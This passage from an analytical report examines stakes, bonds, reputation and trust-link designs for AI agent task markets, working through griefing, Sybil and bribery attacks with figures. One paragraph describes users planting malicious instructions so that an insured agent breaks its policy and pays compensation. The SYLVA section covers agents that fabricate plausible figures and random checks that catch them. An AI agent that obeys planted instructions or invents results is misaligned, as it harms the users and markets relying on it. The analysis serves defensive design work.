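Bundlers can also run separate pools with looser rules. Each pool has its own record, and if one produces too many failures, bundlers throttle it without slowing the main pool. A task market could try out a new kind of work in the same way. ERC-7562 is still under review and includes no data on attacks, so the case for it rests on its logic and arithmetic.

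### Nano: queues sorted by balance

The cryptocurrency Nano charges no transaction fees but requires a small proof-of-work for each transaction, the same kind of defence that Laurie and Clayton examined for email. The proof-of-work didn't prevent a flood of spam in March 2021. CoinDesk's *Nano's Network Flooded With Spam, Nodes Out of Sync* (2021) reported that computers on the network fell out of sync and that developers encouraged their operators to limit bandwidth.

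Since version 22 of its software, Nano has sorted accounts by balance into groups called buckets. Nano's *Protocol Design* explains that the computers that vote on transactions take one transaction from each bucket in turn. Within a bucket, the account that has been inactive longest goes first. An account that sends thousands of transactions therefore moves to the back of its bucket's queue after each one.

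There are now 63 buckets. If all of them have transactions waiting, a spammer in one bucket gets at most one turn in 63, or 1.6 per cent. Unlike a stake, the balance isn't locked.

Senatus, in *The Bucketing System*, argues that an attacker would have to buy Nano to fill more buckets and would then be attacking its own investment. This should discourage an attacker seeking profit, but a griefer might accept the loss or bet on a fall in Nano's price. The griefer could also prepare many accounts and leave them unused for months, which would give them priority over honest accounts that make regular payments.

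An early version of the system could give spammers too many turns. Before version 24 it had 129 buckets, 89 of them for balances below 0.0003 nano, which few people had. Every bucket got equal turns, so an attacker with one account in each of those 89 could in principle have claimed 69 per cent of the turns with less than 0.03 nano in total. The developers then merged these buckets, and now only two of the 63 are for such small balances. A task market could make the same mistake by giving every tier equal capacity, because an attacker could cheaply take over a tier that few honest agents use.

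Nano's documentation describes how the buckets should protect ordinary users but gives no measurements from a later attack. Newer versions of the software also give each connected computer its own queue and limit the backlog of unconfirmed transactions, so even if the network has handled spam well since 2021, the buckets may not be the main reason.

### Agent markets that take a deposit

ClawTasks, a market where agents post and accept paid tasks, required workers to stake 10 per cent of a task's price. According to BestHub's *Clawdbot Evolves*, an article written around the time of the market's launch, workers lost the stake if the requester rejected their work or they missed the deadline. But StartClaw (2026), an unofficial guide, says that by 7 February 2026 ClawTasks offered only free tasks. The stake on a free task is zero, so the site had little time to test its rule. StartClaw doesn't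 explain the change.

Claw Earn, a similar market, lets only one agent start each task, and that agent must lock a stake first. AI Agent Store's *AI Agent Jobs for AI to Human Work with Trustless USDC Escrow*, a post by the market's operator, presents this as a way to avoid duplicated work. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn* lists a higher stake for new workers than for experienced ones. Workers lose the stake if they miss the deadline or the requester rejects their work. If the requester approves the work, the worker gets the stake back and 90 per cent of the task's price, and the platform keeps the other 10 per cent.

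The deterrence condition shows how often requesters would have to catch worthless work for these stakes to be large enough. It assumes that producing such work costs nothing and that a worker caught doing it loses the payment and the whole stake:

| Worker's task | Stake, as a share of the price | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 75% |
| Second and third | 20% | 82% |
| Fourth and later | 10% | 90% |

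The platform approves work automatically if the requester doesn't respond within 48 hours. If one requester in five never checks the work, the detection rate can't exceed 80 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent would be enough to deter a new worker but not an experienced one, unless the experienced worker cared about its ratings and future income. A worker with bad ratings may need the requester's approval before it can start a task.

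The lower stakes for experienced workers also seem fairly easy to obtain. One person with two wallets could pose as both requester and worker and complete three tasks at the usual minimum price of $9. This would cost $2.70 in platform fees, plus transaction fees. The worker would then stake $10 instead of $30 on a $100 task. The published rules don't mention a check for this kind of self-dealing by workers.

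The deposit is more effective against abandoned tasks, because missing a deadline is easy to prove. In the earlier example, a claim cost the attacker two cents and a day's delay cost the requester 50 cents. On Claw Earn, a new worker that abandons a $9 task loses $2.70, more than five days' delay would cost the requester. An experienced worker loses 90 cents, less than the cost of two days' delay. The requester gets a full refund but no compensation for the delay, since AI Agent Store's *Agent Guide* says that slashed stakes go to the platform's treasury.

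Claw Earn also makes requesters pay for some kinds of griefing. A requester that cancels a task before work starts pays $1, or 50 cents in the faster version for tasks between agents. If the worthless specification that cost fifty workers $2.00 appeared there as an ordinary task and its requester then cancelled it, the attacker would pay $1.02 instead of two cents, and the amplification factor would fall from 100 to about 2. When a requester without an established record rejects work, the platform temporarily withholds 70 per cent of the refund, after fees, to discourage unfair rejections.

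Very little evidence shows how these rules work in practice. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Marketplace* lists 20 closed tasks from May to September 2026, some of which may have expired or been cancelled. Ten asked for links or listings on other websites, four promoted Claw Earn itself, five involved trying out another company's services, and one was for business research. The page doesn't show how many workers lost a stake. The deposits also don't protect blogs and forums from the spam that may result when agents post these links there.

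### NEAR's market without a worker deposit

By contrast, NEAR AI, part of the NEAR blockchain project, lists no deposit for workers in its *Agent Market Skill*, the instructions that agents follow to use its market. The market was new when The Cryptonomist (2026) described it in early February 2026. Agents bid on tasks, and the requester puts its payment into escrow once it chooses a worker.

A requester needs a balance of at least 1 NEAR, the network's coin, to post a task. The instructions describe a minimum balance, not a deposit for each task, so one coin may be enough for many worthless posts. Another agent market, dealwork.ai, requires $5. In *The Micro-Balance Problem*, published on that site, Nimbus explains that cheap posting attracts people who never intend to fund a task, and that honest agents waste effort bidding on their listings. A minimum balance keeps out empty accounts,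 but an attacker can keep the money and reuse it.

If a worker submits nothing within 24 hours after its promised delivery time, NEAR's market cancels the assignment and may reopen the slot. A worker that promises to finish in two hours can therefore hold a task for 26 hours without losing money. It must first persuade the requester to choose its bid, unless the requester uses automatic assignment.

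Requesters also have a deadline. If they don't review submitted work within 24 hours, the market opens a dispute without requiring a deposit. Unlike Claw Earn's automatic approval, this doesn't pay a worker just because nobody reviewed the work, but every neglected submission then has to be judged. NEAR AI uses an AI agent for this, according to NEAR AI (2026), so an attacker could try to overload the agent by submitting work to requesters that rarely respond.

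The usage figures come from advertisements that users posted on the market. NEAR AI's *Write blog post*, a job listing, gives 494 agents, 2,000 tasks and 12,000 NEAR in payments, or about 6 NEAR per task. In April 2026, a requester advertising on NEAR AI (2026) claimed to have awarded more than 600 tasks, of which more than 50, or roughly one in twelve, were complete. The others could have been abandoned, rejected or still in progress, so the figure doesn't show how many a deposit would have saved.

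The same requester offered 12 NEAR for someone to build a staking system with tiers from 10 to more than 500 NEAR. The listing, NEAR AI's *Build*, received one bid. It proposes slashing agents' stakes for abandoned jobs, fraud and bad reviews, but it is one user's commission and doesn't show that the market has adopted these tiers.

Completion rates can be low in other markets too. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a site where agents hire people and found that only 37 of 303 listings (12 per cent) were complete and more than half were still open. The site had 12,049 places for workers and received 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing and a maximum of 7,815. An agent that spent half a cent reading each application to the most popular listing would pay about $39 before hiring anyone. Applicants can therefore exhaust a requester's resources even if each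 of them applies only once and wants the job.

### Bug bounties

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws in software, have a similar problem. Someone has to read every report to decide whether the flaw is real, and AI makes it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty in 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-written reports.

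Ending the payments removes the financial reason to send bad reports, but it also stops rewarding good ones. A refundable deposit might preserve the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a valid report earns $500 and that one AI-written report in a hundred is valid. If writing a report costs almost nothing, each one is worth about $5 to the sender on average. A deposit of just over $5, forfeited when the report is wrong, would make sending these reports unprofitable. An honest researcher who is right 40 per cent of the time would earn an average of $200 per report and lose about $3 in forfeited deposits.

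A $5 deposit would be much less effective against someone who wants to waste the maintainers' time. If checking a false report takes $50 worth of work, the amplification factor is still about 10. A $50 deposit would bring it down to one, but the honest researcher would lose that deposit on six reports out of ten.

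## How can stake rules be turned against honest agents?

Attackers can drain an agent's stake just as they can drain its other resources. If a verifier rejects good work, the worker loses its stake as well as its pay. The stake also stays frozen during a dispute, even if the worker eventually wins. A larger stake deters cheating better, but it also lets an attacker inflict a larger loss on an honest worker.

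Blockchain writers often call the amplification factor of such an attack its griefing factor. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) searched for strategies in which an attacker accepts a loss to hurt a rival staking pool, a service that stakes coins for many owners. In one case the attacker lost 0.4 per cent and the victim 10.8 per cent. In another, the attacker lost 2.6 per cent and the victim 2.9 per cent, but the victim had three times the attacker's stake, so the griefing factor was still above three if each figure is a share of that party's own earnings.

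### One dispute in numbers

In the middle tier of the three-tier market, a worker stakes $30 to take a $20 job. Under the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a requester that challenges the result must post a matching bond, here $30. Suppose the dispute lasts a week and the verifier rules wrongly in one case out of ten, whichever side is right. The winner gets the $20, and the loser forfeits its deposit to the market. Compared with accepting the work, each side can expect:

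| | Good work, false challenge | Worthless work, true challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Loses $25 | Gains $15 |
| Worker | Loses $5 | Loses $45 |

Interest on the frozen money adds only about three cents to the requester's costs and five cents to the worker's. A false challenge has a griefing factor of 0.2, meaning the victim loses 20 cents for every dollar the attacker loses, so the bond is an effective deterrent.

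The bond is also much larger than it needs to be. With verifier error rate e, a requester that just wants free work gains nothing from a false challenge if

bond > price × e ÷ (1 − e)

which is $2.22 here. Against a requester that wants to hurt the worker, a bond of about $7.80 brings the griefing factor down to one. The matching rule demands $30 because the worker's stake is $30, and that figure comes from the deterrence condition for cheating workers, a separate problem.

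The excess discourages valid challenges. A requester recovers $20 if it wins and forfeits $30 if it loses, so a challenge is worth making only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. With an $8 bond, a 29 per cent chance would be enough. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the added cost as (1 − P) × bond, where P is the challenger's estimate of the chance that the result is wrong. A requester that suspects a subtle fault in its translated library, but isn't certain, will probably pay rather than challenge. If the verifier errs 40 per cent of the time, even a requester that is certain of the fault gains nothing on average by challenging.

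Poor requesters are worse off, because one that has spent its whole $100 on five $20 jobs can't post any bond. If workers can see its balance on a public blockchain, they can send it junk and collect full pay. The market could make every requester set aside the bond in advance, but then each $20 job would tie up $50.

A small bond may not cover the cost of a ruling. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) relies on Kleros, an arbitration service that reimburses the winner's fee from the loser's deposit. This makes frivolous disputes expensive, but if a human ruling costs $25, an $8 deposit can't cover it. The paper also warns that lower bonds make challenges easier and griefing cheaper.

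### Disputes opened only to freeze money

A frozen stake can cost a worker with little capital much more than lost interest. Suppose the worker has only $30 for stakes and normally completes one $20 job a day, earning $8 after $12 in costs. A week-long dispute freezes its stake, so it can't work and loses $56 in profit. The $5 expected loss from a wrong ruling brings the total to $61, compared with $25 for the requester. The griefing factor is therefore about 2.4, despite the matching bond.

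If the challenger may withdraw just before the ruling and take back its bond, the attack costs about three cents in interest and the factor rises to nearly 2,000. A rule against free withdrawal would protect this worker much more than a larger bond would.

Faster rulings would help too. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the major dispute systems for blockchain computation allow roughly seven days because an attacker might keep an honest party's moves off the ledger until that party misses a deadline and loses. A market for $20 jobs could accept more of that risk in exchange for a shorter limit. With a one-day limit, the dispute would cost the worker $8 in lost profit.

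### Making an honest worker fail

An attacker can make an honest worker lose its stake without a false ruling by causing the worker's output to be wrong. For example, the agent that plans a job could send corrupted instructions. If the worker followed them, the verifier would correctly find a fault in the output.

*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a market protocol with a defence against planners that get honest workers slashed by giving them corrupted input. In its test task, four agents work together to settle an invoice, and each signs a receipt that fixes the exact input it received. If the customer rejects the result, the verifier gives the disputed input to at least three other agents. If they produce the same output as the worker, the protocol clears the worker and blames the planner, which drops in the market's ranking. The market pays any slashed stake to the customer, so a planner can't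 profit directly by getting workers slashed.

This separation fails when the customer plans its own job, as it does in SYLVA's version on the Starknet blockchain. There, a slash pays the customer 0.5 STRK, the network's coin. A rejected four-step job costs at most about 0.14 STRK, which covers the four steps and three replays of one step. A customer could therefore profit by fooling the replay, which it might do by controlling two of the three peers, because a two-thirds majority decides. Zhao requires the peers to be independent and to have their own stakes, but one owner could put up the stakes for several peers.

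The contract automatically deactivates an agent when its remaining stake is less than the amount of one slash. This prevents a cheating agent from continuing to work with almost no stake left to lose. But because each agent stakes 2 STRK, four false rulings would also remove an honest competitor from the market.

SYLVA also repeats 5 to 10 per cent of steps at random, without waiting for a complaint, to catch agents that invent plausible figures. Zhao tested the protocol on 64 simulated agents and on 32 agents that used a live DeepSeek model:

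| | Simulated agents | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent agents penalised: full protocol | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Innocent agents penalised: all four agents share the blame | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Jobs completed: full protocol | 83% | 97% |
| Jobs completed: all four agents share the blame | 14% | 96% |
| Jobs until fabricators had at most 5% of traffic: full protocol | 172 | 60 |
| Jobs until fabricators had at most 5% of traffic: no random probes | 384 | 67 |

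Shared blame was disastrous in the simulation because it pushed accurate specialists below mediocre generalists in the ranking. With the live model, the generalists were too inaccurate to replace the specialists. The evidence for random probes is weaker, because the simulated figure of 384 has a margin of error of 267 and the live difference of seven jobs could easily be due to chance.

The 2 per cent penalty rate is less impressive because Zhao built a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent into the checker. Both experiments also used a simulated replay that was given the correct output for each step. They tested carelessness more than malice, since two planners made random errors in 2 per cent of jobs and a third in 35 per cent, and none chose its victims or adapted to the defence. A real peer vote on Starknet's test network slashed one agent, a planted fabricator.

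A real vote can also punish the only agent that is right. Zhao acknowledges that just after a rule changes, three peers with the old tariff can outvote the first agent to learn the new one. An attacker could wait for that moment to open a dispute. The vote requires the peers' outputs to match exactly, which suits invoice sums but not translations or reports.

Customers can induce a breach more directly. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's provider compensates users when the agent breaks a promise. A user could plant malicious instructions, cause a breach and collect the compensation. The design permits this, on the reasoning that an agent should follow its policy whatever the user writes. Users must post a bond to make a claim, and the provider pays at most once per promise in each session. But the provider loses by default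 if it can't produce a matching record in time, so a false claim is most likely to succeed when the provider is overloaded.

An attacker that steals a key can destroy a stake without a dispute. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) explains that a thief with a validator's signing key can trigger slashing by running the validator on a second machine. The owner can't prevent this by withdrawing, because the stake stays at risk until the exit is complete, and the thief can set up a program that triggers slashing as soon as the owner tries to withdraw. The thief can therefore demand a ransom for leaving the stake alone. An agent that keeps its key on an internet-connected server has a similar weakness, and a thief can demand a larger ransom when the stake is larger.

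### Bribed verifiers and friendly challengers

A false ruling on the $20 job is worth $20 to the requester if the market keeps the worker's stake, and $50 if the requester receives it. The requester can offer the verifier a bribe of up to that amount. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty*, the verifier also posts a bond, which it may lose if someone challenges a wrong ruling. If appeals expose 80 per cent of bribed rulings, the bond must exceed $25 to deter the largest bribe when the market keeps the stake, and $62.50 when the requester receives it. The worker must also be able to afford the appeal.

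This is a good reason not to pay forfeited stakes to the winner. But somebody has to spend money on checking, and the stake is the obvious source of a reward. Rewards let a cheat slash itself through a second account, as with rate-limiting nullifiers. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, found the same weakness in rollups, which process transactions outside a main blockchain and post the results to it. If the winner receives a share α of the stake, the cheat loses only

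(1 − α) × stake

If a cheat stakes $30 and collects the challenger's reward of 90 per cent itself, it loses only $3. Honest challengers who paid to check the work get nothing. According to Lee, most rollups promise the winner all or nearly all of the deposit, while Arbitrum, a large rollup on Ethereum, guarantees only 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the cheat would lose $29.70, but the 30-cent reward wouldn't be enough to pay anyone to check a $20 job.

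Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, looked for a reward between these extremes. They would split it equally among all successful challengers and destroy the rest of the stake. Suppose four challengers spend $3 each on a case with a $30 stake. The reward must be at least 40 per cent of the stake to cover their costs. If the cheat controls half of the challengers and should still lose at least 70 per cent of the stake, the reward can be at most 60 per cent. With eight challengers, the minimum rises to 80 per cent, so no reward meets both conditions and the market needs a larger stake. If only one challenger can win and the cheat can sell the first place in the queue, they prove that no stake is large enough to guarantee that honest challengers break even.

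### Many bonded opponents at once

The best-developed theory of how an honest party can survive many staked opponents comes from work on rollups. Anyone can contest a rollup's result by posting a stake and a different result. Repeating the whole computation on Ethereum is impractical, so the two sides repeatedly halve the part they disagree on until one small step is left, which Ethereum checks. An attacker can post thousands of false results, and the honest defender has to defeat them all before its money runs out.

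Arbitrum's original system limited each party to one match at a time. An attacker with N accounts could post one false result, back the correct result with all its other accounts, and have those accounts lose to the false one as slowly as possible. This would delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods of roughly a week each, or about 20 weeks with ten accounts. To prevent this, Arbitrum admitted only a short list of approved parties.

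*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement. Each party must commit to every intermediate state of the computation, so any honest party can continue the defence of the correct result, and one honest stake is enough to back it. All matches run at the same time, so a dispute adds about a week however many accounts the attacker has. The defender's costs still grow with the number of false claims. It is reimbursed only after winning, so it needs enough money to last through the dispute.

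Alvarez and colleagues measure this risk with a resource ratio, the attackers' costs divided by the defender's, which is roughly the inverse of the amplification factor. Arbitrum settles disputes at three levels of detail, and false claims at one level can force the defender to post stakes at the next. Keeping the ratio above one therefore requires stakes that grow exponentially from the lowest level to the highest. According to Arbitrum, the stakes are 79, 555 and 3,600 ether, and attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defender spends. At the exchange rate on the same page, 3,600 ether is about $9 million. A ratio of 1,000 would have required a stake of a million ether, or $2.56 billion.

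The top stake also has to cover the harm from delay. Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion in October 2024. At 5 per cent interest a year, a week's delay in withdrawing all of it would cost users about $3.3 million.

Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, reduced the defender's costs by holding a tournament. Claims compete in groups of four, so an honest defender has at most three matches at a time. A claim drops out only after it has failed to win its group 21 times, because an attacker might be blocking honest moves. False claims mostly eliminate one another, and raising their number from 16 to a million lengthens the dispute only from about 22 days to 35. Nehab and colleagues compared what a defender would need, in ether, against attackers who are willing to lose 3 million:

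| Design | Defender's bond | Other expenses | Defender's money per ether the attackers lose | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 0.000003 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0013 | 1 week |
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 0.155 | 1 week |

Honest parties would have to raise about $1.2 billion to counter such an attack in the three-level version that Arbitrum uses. They can pool their money without trusting one another. But even after they win, the contract can't identify which lower-level stakes came from honest parties, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, so repayment needs additional methods.

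A bond large enough to protect the defender may still be too small to protect users who have to wait. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, argues that Dave's bond is too small to prevent delay. Shoup helped design BoLD, but the calculation is easy to check. One false claim costs an attacker 3 ether and holds up withdrawals for 1.75 days. In an ordinary week, this would cost users about 1.4 ether in lost interest, a griefing factor of about 0.5. If the attacker waited for a single withdrawal of 100,000 ether, the loss would be about 24 ether and the factor 8. If users tried to withdraw a total of a million ether at once, the factor would be about 80.

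Alvarez and colleagues suggest a bond that rises with each rival claim. If the first claim costs $1, the second $2 and so on, 100 false claims cost the attackers $5,050, while an honest claim posted last costs $101. The bond stays small when nobody is attacking, and setting it doesn't require guessing the attackers' budget. But a poor challenger may not have $101, so the attackers can still shut it out.

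Under Shoup's own proposal, the defender would answer about ten false claims one by one, then produce a single cryptographic proof of the whole computation. Shoup estimates that this would limit the defender's total spending to about 1.8 ether against any number of opponents, with a bond of 0.16 ether. None of these designs has been tested much in real disputes, and one participant in the discussion of Shoup's post remarked that such disputes aren't really happening.

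They also assume a referee that never makes a mistake, which a task market doesn't have. If the referee were wrong 10 per cent of the time and seven accounts could challenge the same good translation one after another, the worker would have a 52 per cent chance of losing its stake. The market could apply Shoup's idea by combining all challenges to a result into one careful ruling. The worker's risk would then stay at 10 per cent, however many accounts the attacker opened.

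## Who is shut out by a stake, and can reputation or identity replace it?

A stake tests whether an agent has money, so it can shut out a capable newcomer that has none. In the three-tier market, a worker needs $880 to take the $800 job. An attacker with $10,000 can lock up that sum on its first day, losing about 84 cents a week in interest. An honest newcomer with no money has to begin in the basic tier. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps five cents from each after fees and tokens, it needs 84 days to save $42, which covers the $30 stake on a $20 job and the $12 the job costs to perform. At one such job a day and $8 profit on each, it needs another 105 days to reach $880. In total, the newcomer waits more than six months, even if it is as skilled as the attacker.

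Deposits on bids would raise the barrier further. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that workers lock a small bond with each bid, to discourage junk bids and Sybil identities. In their example, a worker bids $5 for a job and locks a 50-cent bond. If fifty equally good workers bid on every job, each wins about one in fifty. A worker would then need about fifty open bids, with $25 locked, to expect to win one $5 job, and a worker with only $5 available for bonds could have just ten bids open at a time.

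Poor requesters can lose out too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety may become a luxury good. Users with little money may have to accept unverified work and bear more of the failures. Competition adds to the pressure, since an agent that skips its checks can charge less. Tomašev and colleagues want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for certain work, such as financial transactions and the handling of health data. But if a compulsory check costs $2, nobody will post a ten-cent task that requires it unless someone else pays for the check.

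### Pooled, borrowed and granted stakes

Workers without capital could pool their money. Suppose 100 of them put in $10 each, which is enough to back one top-tier job at a time. If a member steals the $800 and the market catches the theft, the pool loses $880, but the thief's share of that loss is only $8.80. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, the thief's expected profit is about $792. If the thief had staked the full $880 itself, it would have lost $36 on average. The pool therefore has to find out which members it can trust, which the stake was meant to make unnecessary. A pool is also a better target for griefing, because one false ruling costs 100 workers money and leaves them all unable to take valuable jobs.

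A sponsor could instead lend a worker the stake for a fee. If one borrower in a hundred is a thief, lending $880 for a week costs the sponsor $8.36 in expected losses and 84 cents in interest, so it must charge at least $9.20. If one in ten is a thief, it must charge about $84. That is more than the $60 an honest worker expects to earn from the job, but far less than the $800 a thief expects to steal. Honest borrowers therefore leave, the share of thieves rises, and the fee has to rise again. A sponsor can avoid this by examining each worker before it lends, but the sponsor then decides who may enter the market and may favour its own agents.

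Another option is to give everyone the same starting budget. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues would give each user an equal amount of a special currency, which the user's agents could spend on computing power, data or priority for their tasks. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal purchasing power. The auction is fair if, at the end, nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents would still bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other provision.

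If newcomers can withdraw a $30 grant that serves as their stake, many will take the money and leave. If they can't withdraw it, a cheat that already plans to leave loses nothing when the market slashes the grant, so the grant deters only agents that value their future access to the market.

Grants also attract Sybil identities. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human controls the account. BrightID infers uniqueness from a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin scans the iris. Neither can stop people from selling their credentials. If 1,000 people sold theirs for $5 each, an attacker would pay $5,000 and collect $30,000 in grants.

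### Why newcomers pay dues

An agent earns a reputation by working rather than by putting up capital, but it can escape a bad one by returning under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem with strangers who meet repeatedly in changing pairs and can each cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see a name's history, but a new name is free. If people trusted newcomers, a cheat could keep its gain and start again under another name, so people have to treat newcomers about as badly as known cheats.

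Even newcomers who have done nothing wrong must accept poor treatment until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better than this while new names are free.

The condition that determines the size of a stake also determines the dues a market needs. Suppose cheating on a $20 job gains $20 and the market detects it 80 per cent of the time. A new name must then cost at least $25 in forgone income. If newcomers earn $3 per job instead of $8, they pay that in five jobs. The dues are 0.6 per cent of what a worker could have earned if it completes 500 jobs, but 31 per cent if it leaves after ten. Dues require no savings, so poor workers can enter the market, but unlike a stake, dues are never refunded.

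*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a seller that switched names in this way. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest party ran several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. When the reputation of one of its names fell below 0.3, it retired that name and opened another, which started at 0.8. With three false sellers, the dishonest party took less than 5 per cent of revenue from each of the three language models that acted as buyers. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent.

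The buyers resisted fairly well, considering that three-quarters of the sellers were false. But the starting reputation of 0.8 was generous, since the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 and, by Friedman and Resnick's argument, a new name should start no higher than a discredited one. Karten and colleagues didn't test a lower starting reputation, which would also have made it harder for honest newcomers to sell anything.

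### Reputation on ERC-8004

The ERC-8004 registries are vulnerable to Sybil attacks because both names and ratings are cheap. A rating typically costs less than six cents, and Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers as suspected Sybils. On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged accounts wrote 96 per cent of all ratings.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, 86.8 per cent of rated agents on Base and 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain had none left, compared with 15.8 per cent on Ethereum. On Base, which had the most ratings, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that x402 normally uses. Most of the others had probably never bought anything from an agent through x402.

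Even a long and honest record gives little protection, because the standard's summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it to zero. The contract accepts such numbers because developers also use the field for other quantities, such as revenue in dollars. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 helps only a little. To lift an average from m to a target t, an attacker then needs

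number of top ratings = existing ratings × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t)

An agent with 20 ratings and an average of 80 needs 20 more ratings to raise its average to 90. On Base, those 20 ratings cost about five cents in total, while the middle tier requires a $30 stake. An attacker could also buy an identity that already has good ratings, since each identity is a transferable token and its ratings stay with it.

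Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, limiting what each reviewer can contribute, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Evidence of payment alone would be weak, because an attacker can pay its own seller and get the money back. They therefore also suggest that influence should cost more when the consequences are greater, for example by making reviewers post a stake that they lose after a successful dispute. But requiring a stake brings back, for reviewers, the barrier that reputation was supposed to remove.

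Genuine reputation is scarce as well. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, counted about 34,000 agents. It found that 95 per cent had no clients and only 179 had more than one, so a rule barring agents without a record would have excluded almost every agent.

### AgentValve: trust with a spending limit

AgentValve, the network of trust links by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money buyers can lose to sellers they have reason to doubt, without determining a seller's true reputation. Each link has a capacity in dollars that represents how far one agent trusts another.

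Suppose A, B and C are honest, and M is an attacker that runs any number of false sellers. A wants to buy something for $12 from one of them:

| Link | Capacity at the start | Free after A pays $12 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | $15 | $5 |
| A to C | $10 | $8 |
| B to M | $10 | $0 |
| C to M | $10 | $8 |
| M to the false seller | $1,000 | $988 |

The purchase proceeds as follows:

1. A program called a pathfinder looks for routes. Here it sends $10 through B and $2 through C.
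2. A smart contract checks that every link has enough free capacity. It then pays the seller and reserves that capacity, all in one step, so two purchases can't rely on the same trust.
3. A reports on the result. A good report frees the reserved capacity and creates a direct link of $12 from A to the seller. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, only frees the capacity. A bad report destroys it, and the figures in the last column become permanent.

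The contract never returns the $12 to A. But after a bad report, only $8 of trust still leads to M, so M can take at most $20 from all honest buyers together, which is the combined capacity of the two links from honest agents to M. Adding false sellers or raising the capacities between them to a million dollars would not change this limit, because every route from an honest buyer must use one of those two links.

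Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a network of 1,055 agents, which they built from Ethereum transactions. They marked several groups of agents as hostile and attached up to 10,000 false identities to them. The attacker's takings grew 10,000-fold under two simpler systems, which counted good reports or added up reported sales, but didn't grow at all under AgentValve. This confirms that the software matches the proof, but the attackers only added identities and didn't spend months winning trust.

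A thief could profit by earning trust first. A new seller pays a joining fee, say $5, and receives $5 of capacity from a TrustRoot, one of the trusted agents from which the network starts. In the best case, each satisfied customer adds a link as large as the sale, which doubles the seller's capacity. After eight honest sales, the seller would have $1,280 of capacity and could steal that much. Capacity also limits only how much the seller can steal at one time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the seller can cheat them again.

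#### Using up other agents' trust

Bad reports also destroy capacity between honest agents. In the example, A's link to B fell from $15 to $5, although B did nothing wrong. A hostile buyer can cause this loss deliberately once it has paid for a link into the honest part of the network.

Suppose M pays B $10 for real work and reports that it was good. M can then send a $10 payment through B and two other honest agents to one of its own sellers, a route of four links. When M files a bad report on that payment, the two links between honest agents lose $10 each. M has paid honest agents $10 and destroyed $20 of capacity, a factor of two. If the seller is honest instead, three links between honest agents lose $10 each, but M has paid honest agents $20, so the factor is 1.5. Both factors are below the limit of three that Zhang and colleagues prove for four-link routes. The true cost to M may be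 much lower than $10, because it also received B's work.

M can also do damage without filing a bad report. It can leave a payment to its own seller unresolved until the deadline, which blocks the capacity along the route, then do it again. M gets the money back each time, so it pays only transaction fees. Zhang and colleagues recognise this attack and leave the defence for future work. Shorter routes would reduce the damage but connect fewer buyers and sellers.

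When Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of agents from the Ethereum network, a limit of two links and one route allowed 13 purchases. The loosest limits, ten links and eight routes, allowed 50. Another 44 were impossible under any limits because the two agents had too little trust between them. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, eight links and two routes were enough for 99 per cent of purchases. A young market, where trust is still sparse, would therefore refuse many honest buyers when it most needs them.

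#### Fees and trusted starting points

A simple payment over one existing link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in fees at the Ethereum prices that Zhang and colleagues assume. That is at most about 1 per cent of a $20 job, but it can be twice the price of a ten-cent task. A payment over one route of eight links costs roughly $0.11 to $0.56. Cheaper blockchains should reduce these fees, though the experiments didn't test any.

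The joining fee is a form of the dues Friedman and Resnick described. A seller that pays $5 and steals $5 gains nothing, and splitting the money among many identities doesn't help. The fee is smaller than a $30 stake but isn't refundable.

Each TrustRoot also has a limited budget for admitting sellers. An attacker could use up a $1,000 budget by paying $1,000 in fees, which would keep new sellers out until the budget was refilled. It could then try to recover the money by using the $1,000 of capacity it had bought to defraud buyers.

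The proofs assume that every TrustRoot is honest. Someone has to choose them when the market starts, and a corrupt one could give hostile sellers capacity without charging them. AgentValve needs no operator to approve individual agents, but it depends on the initial choice of TrustRoots.

### Anduin: ratings from payments alone

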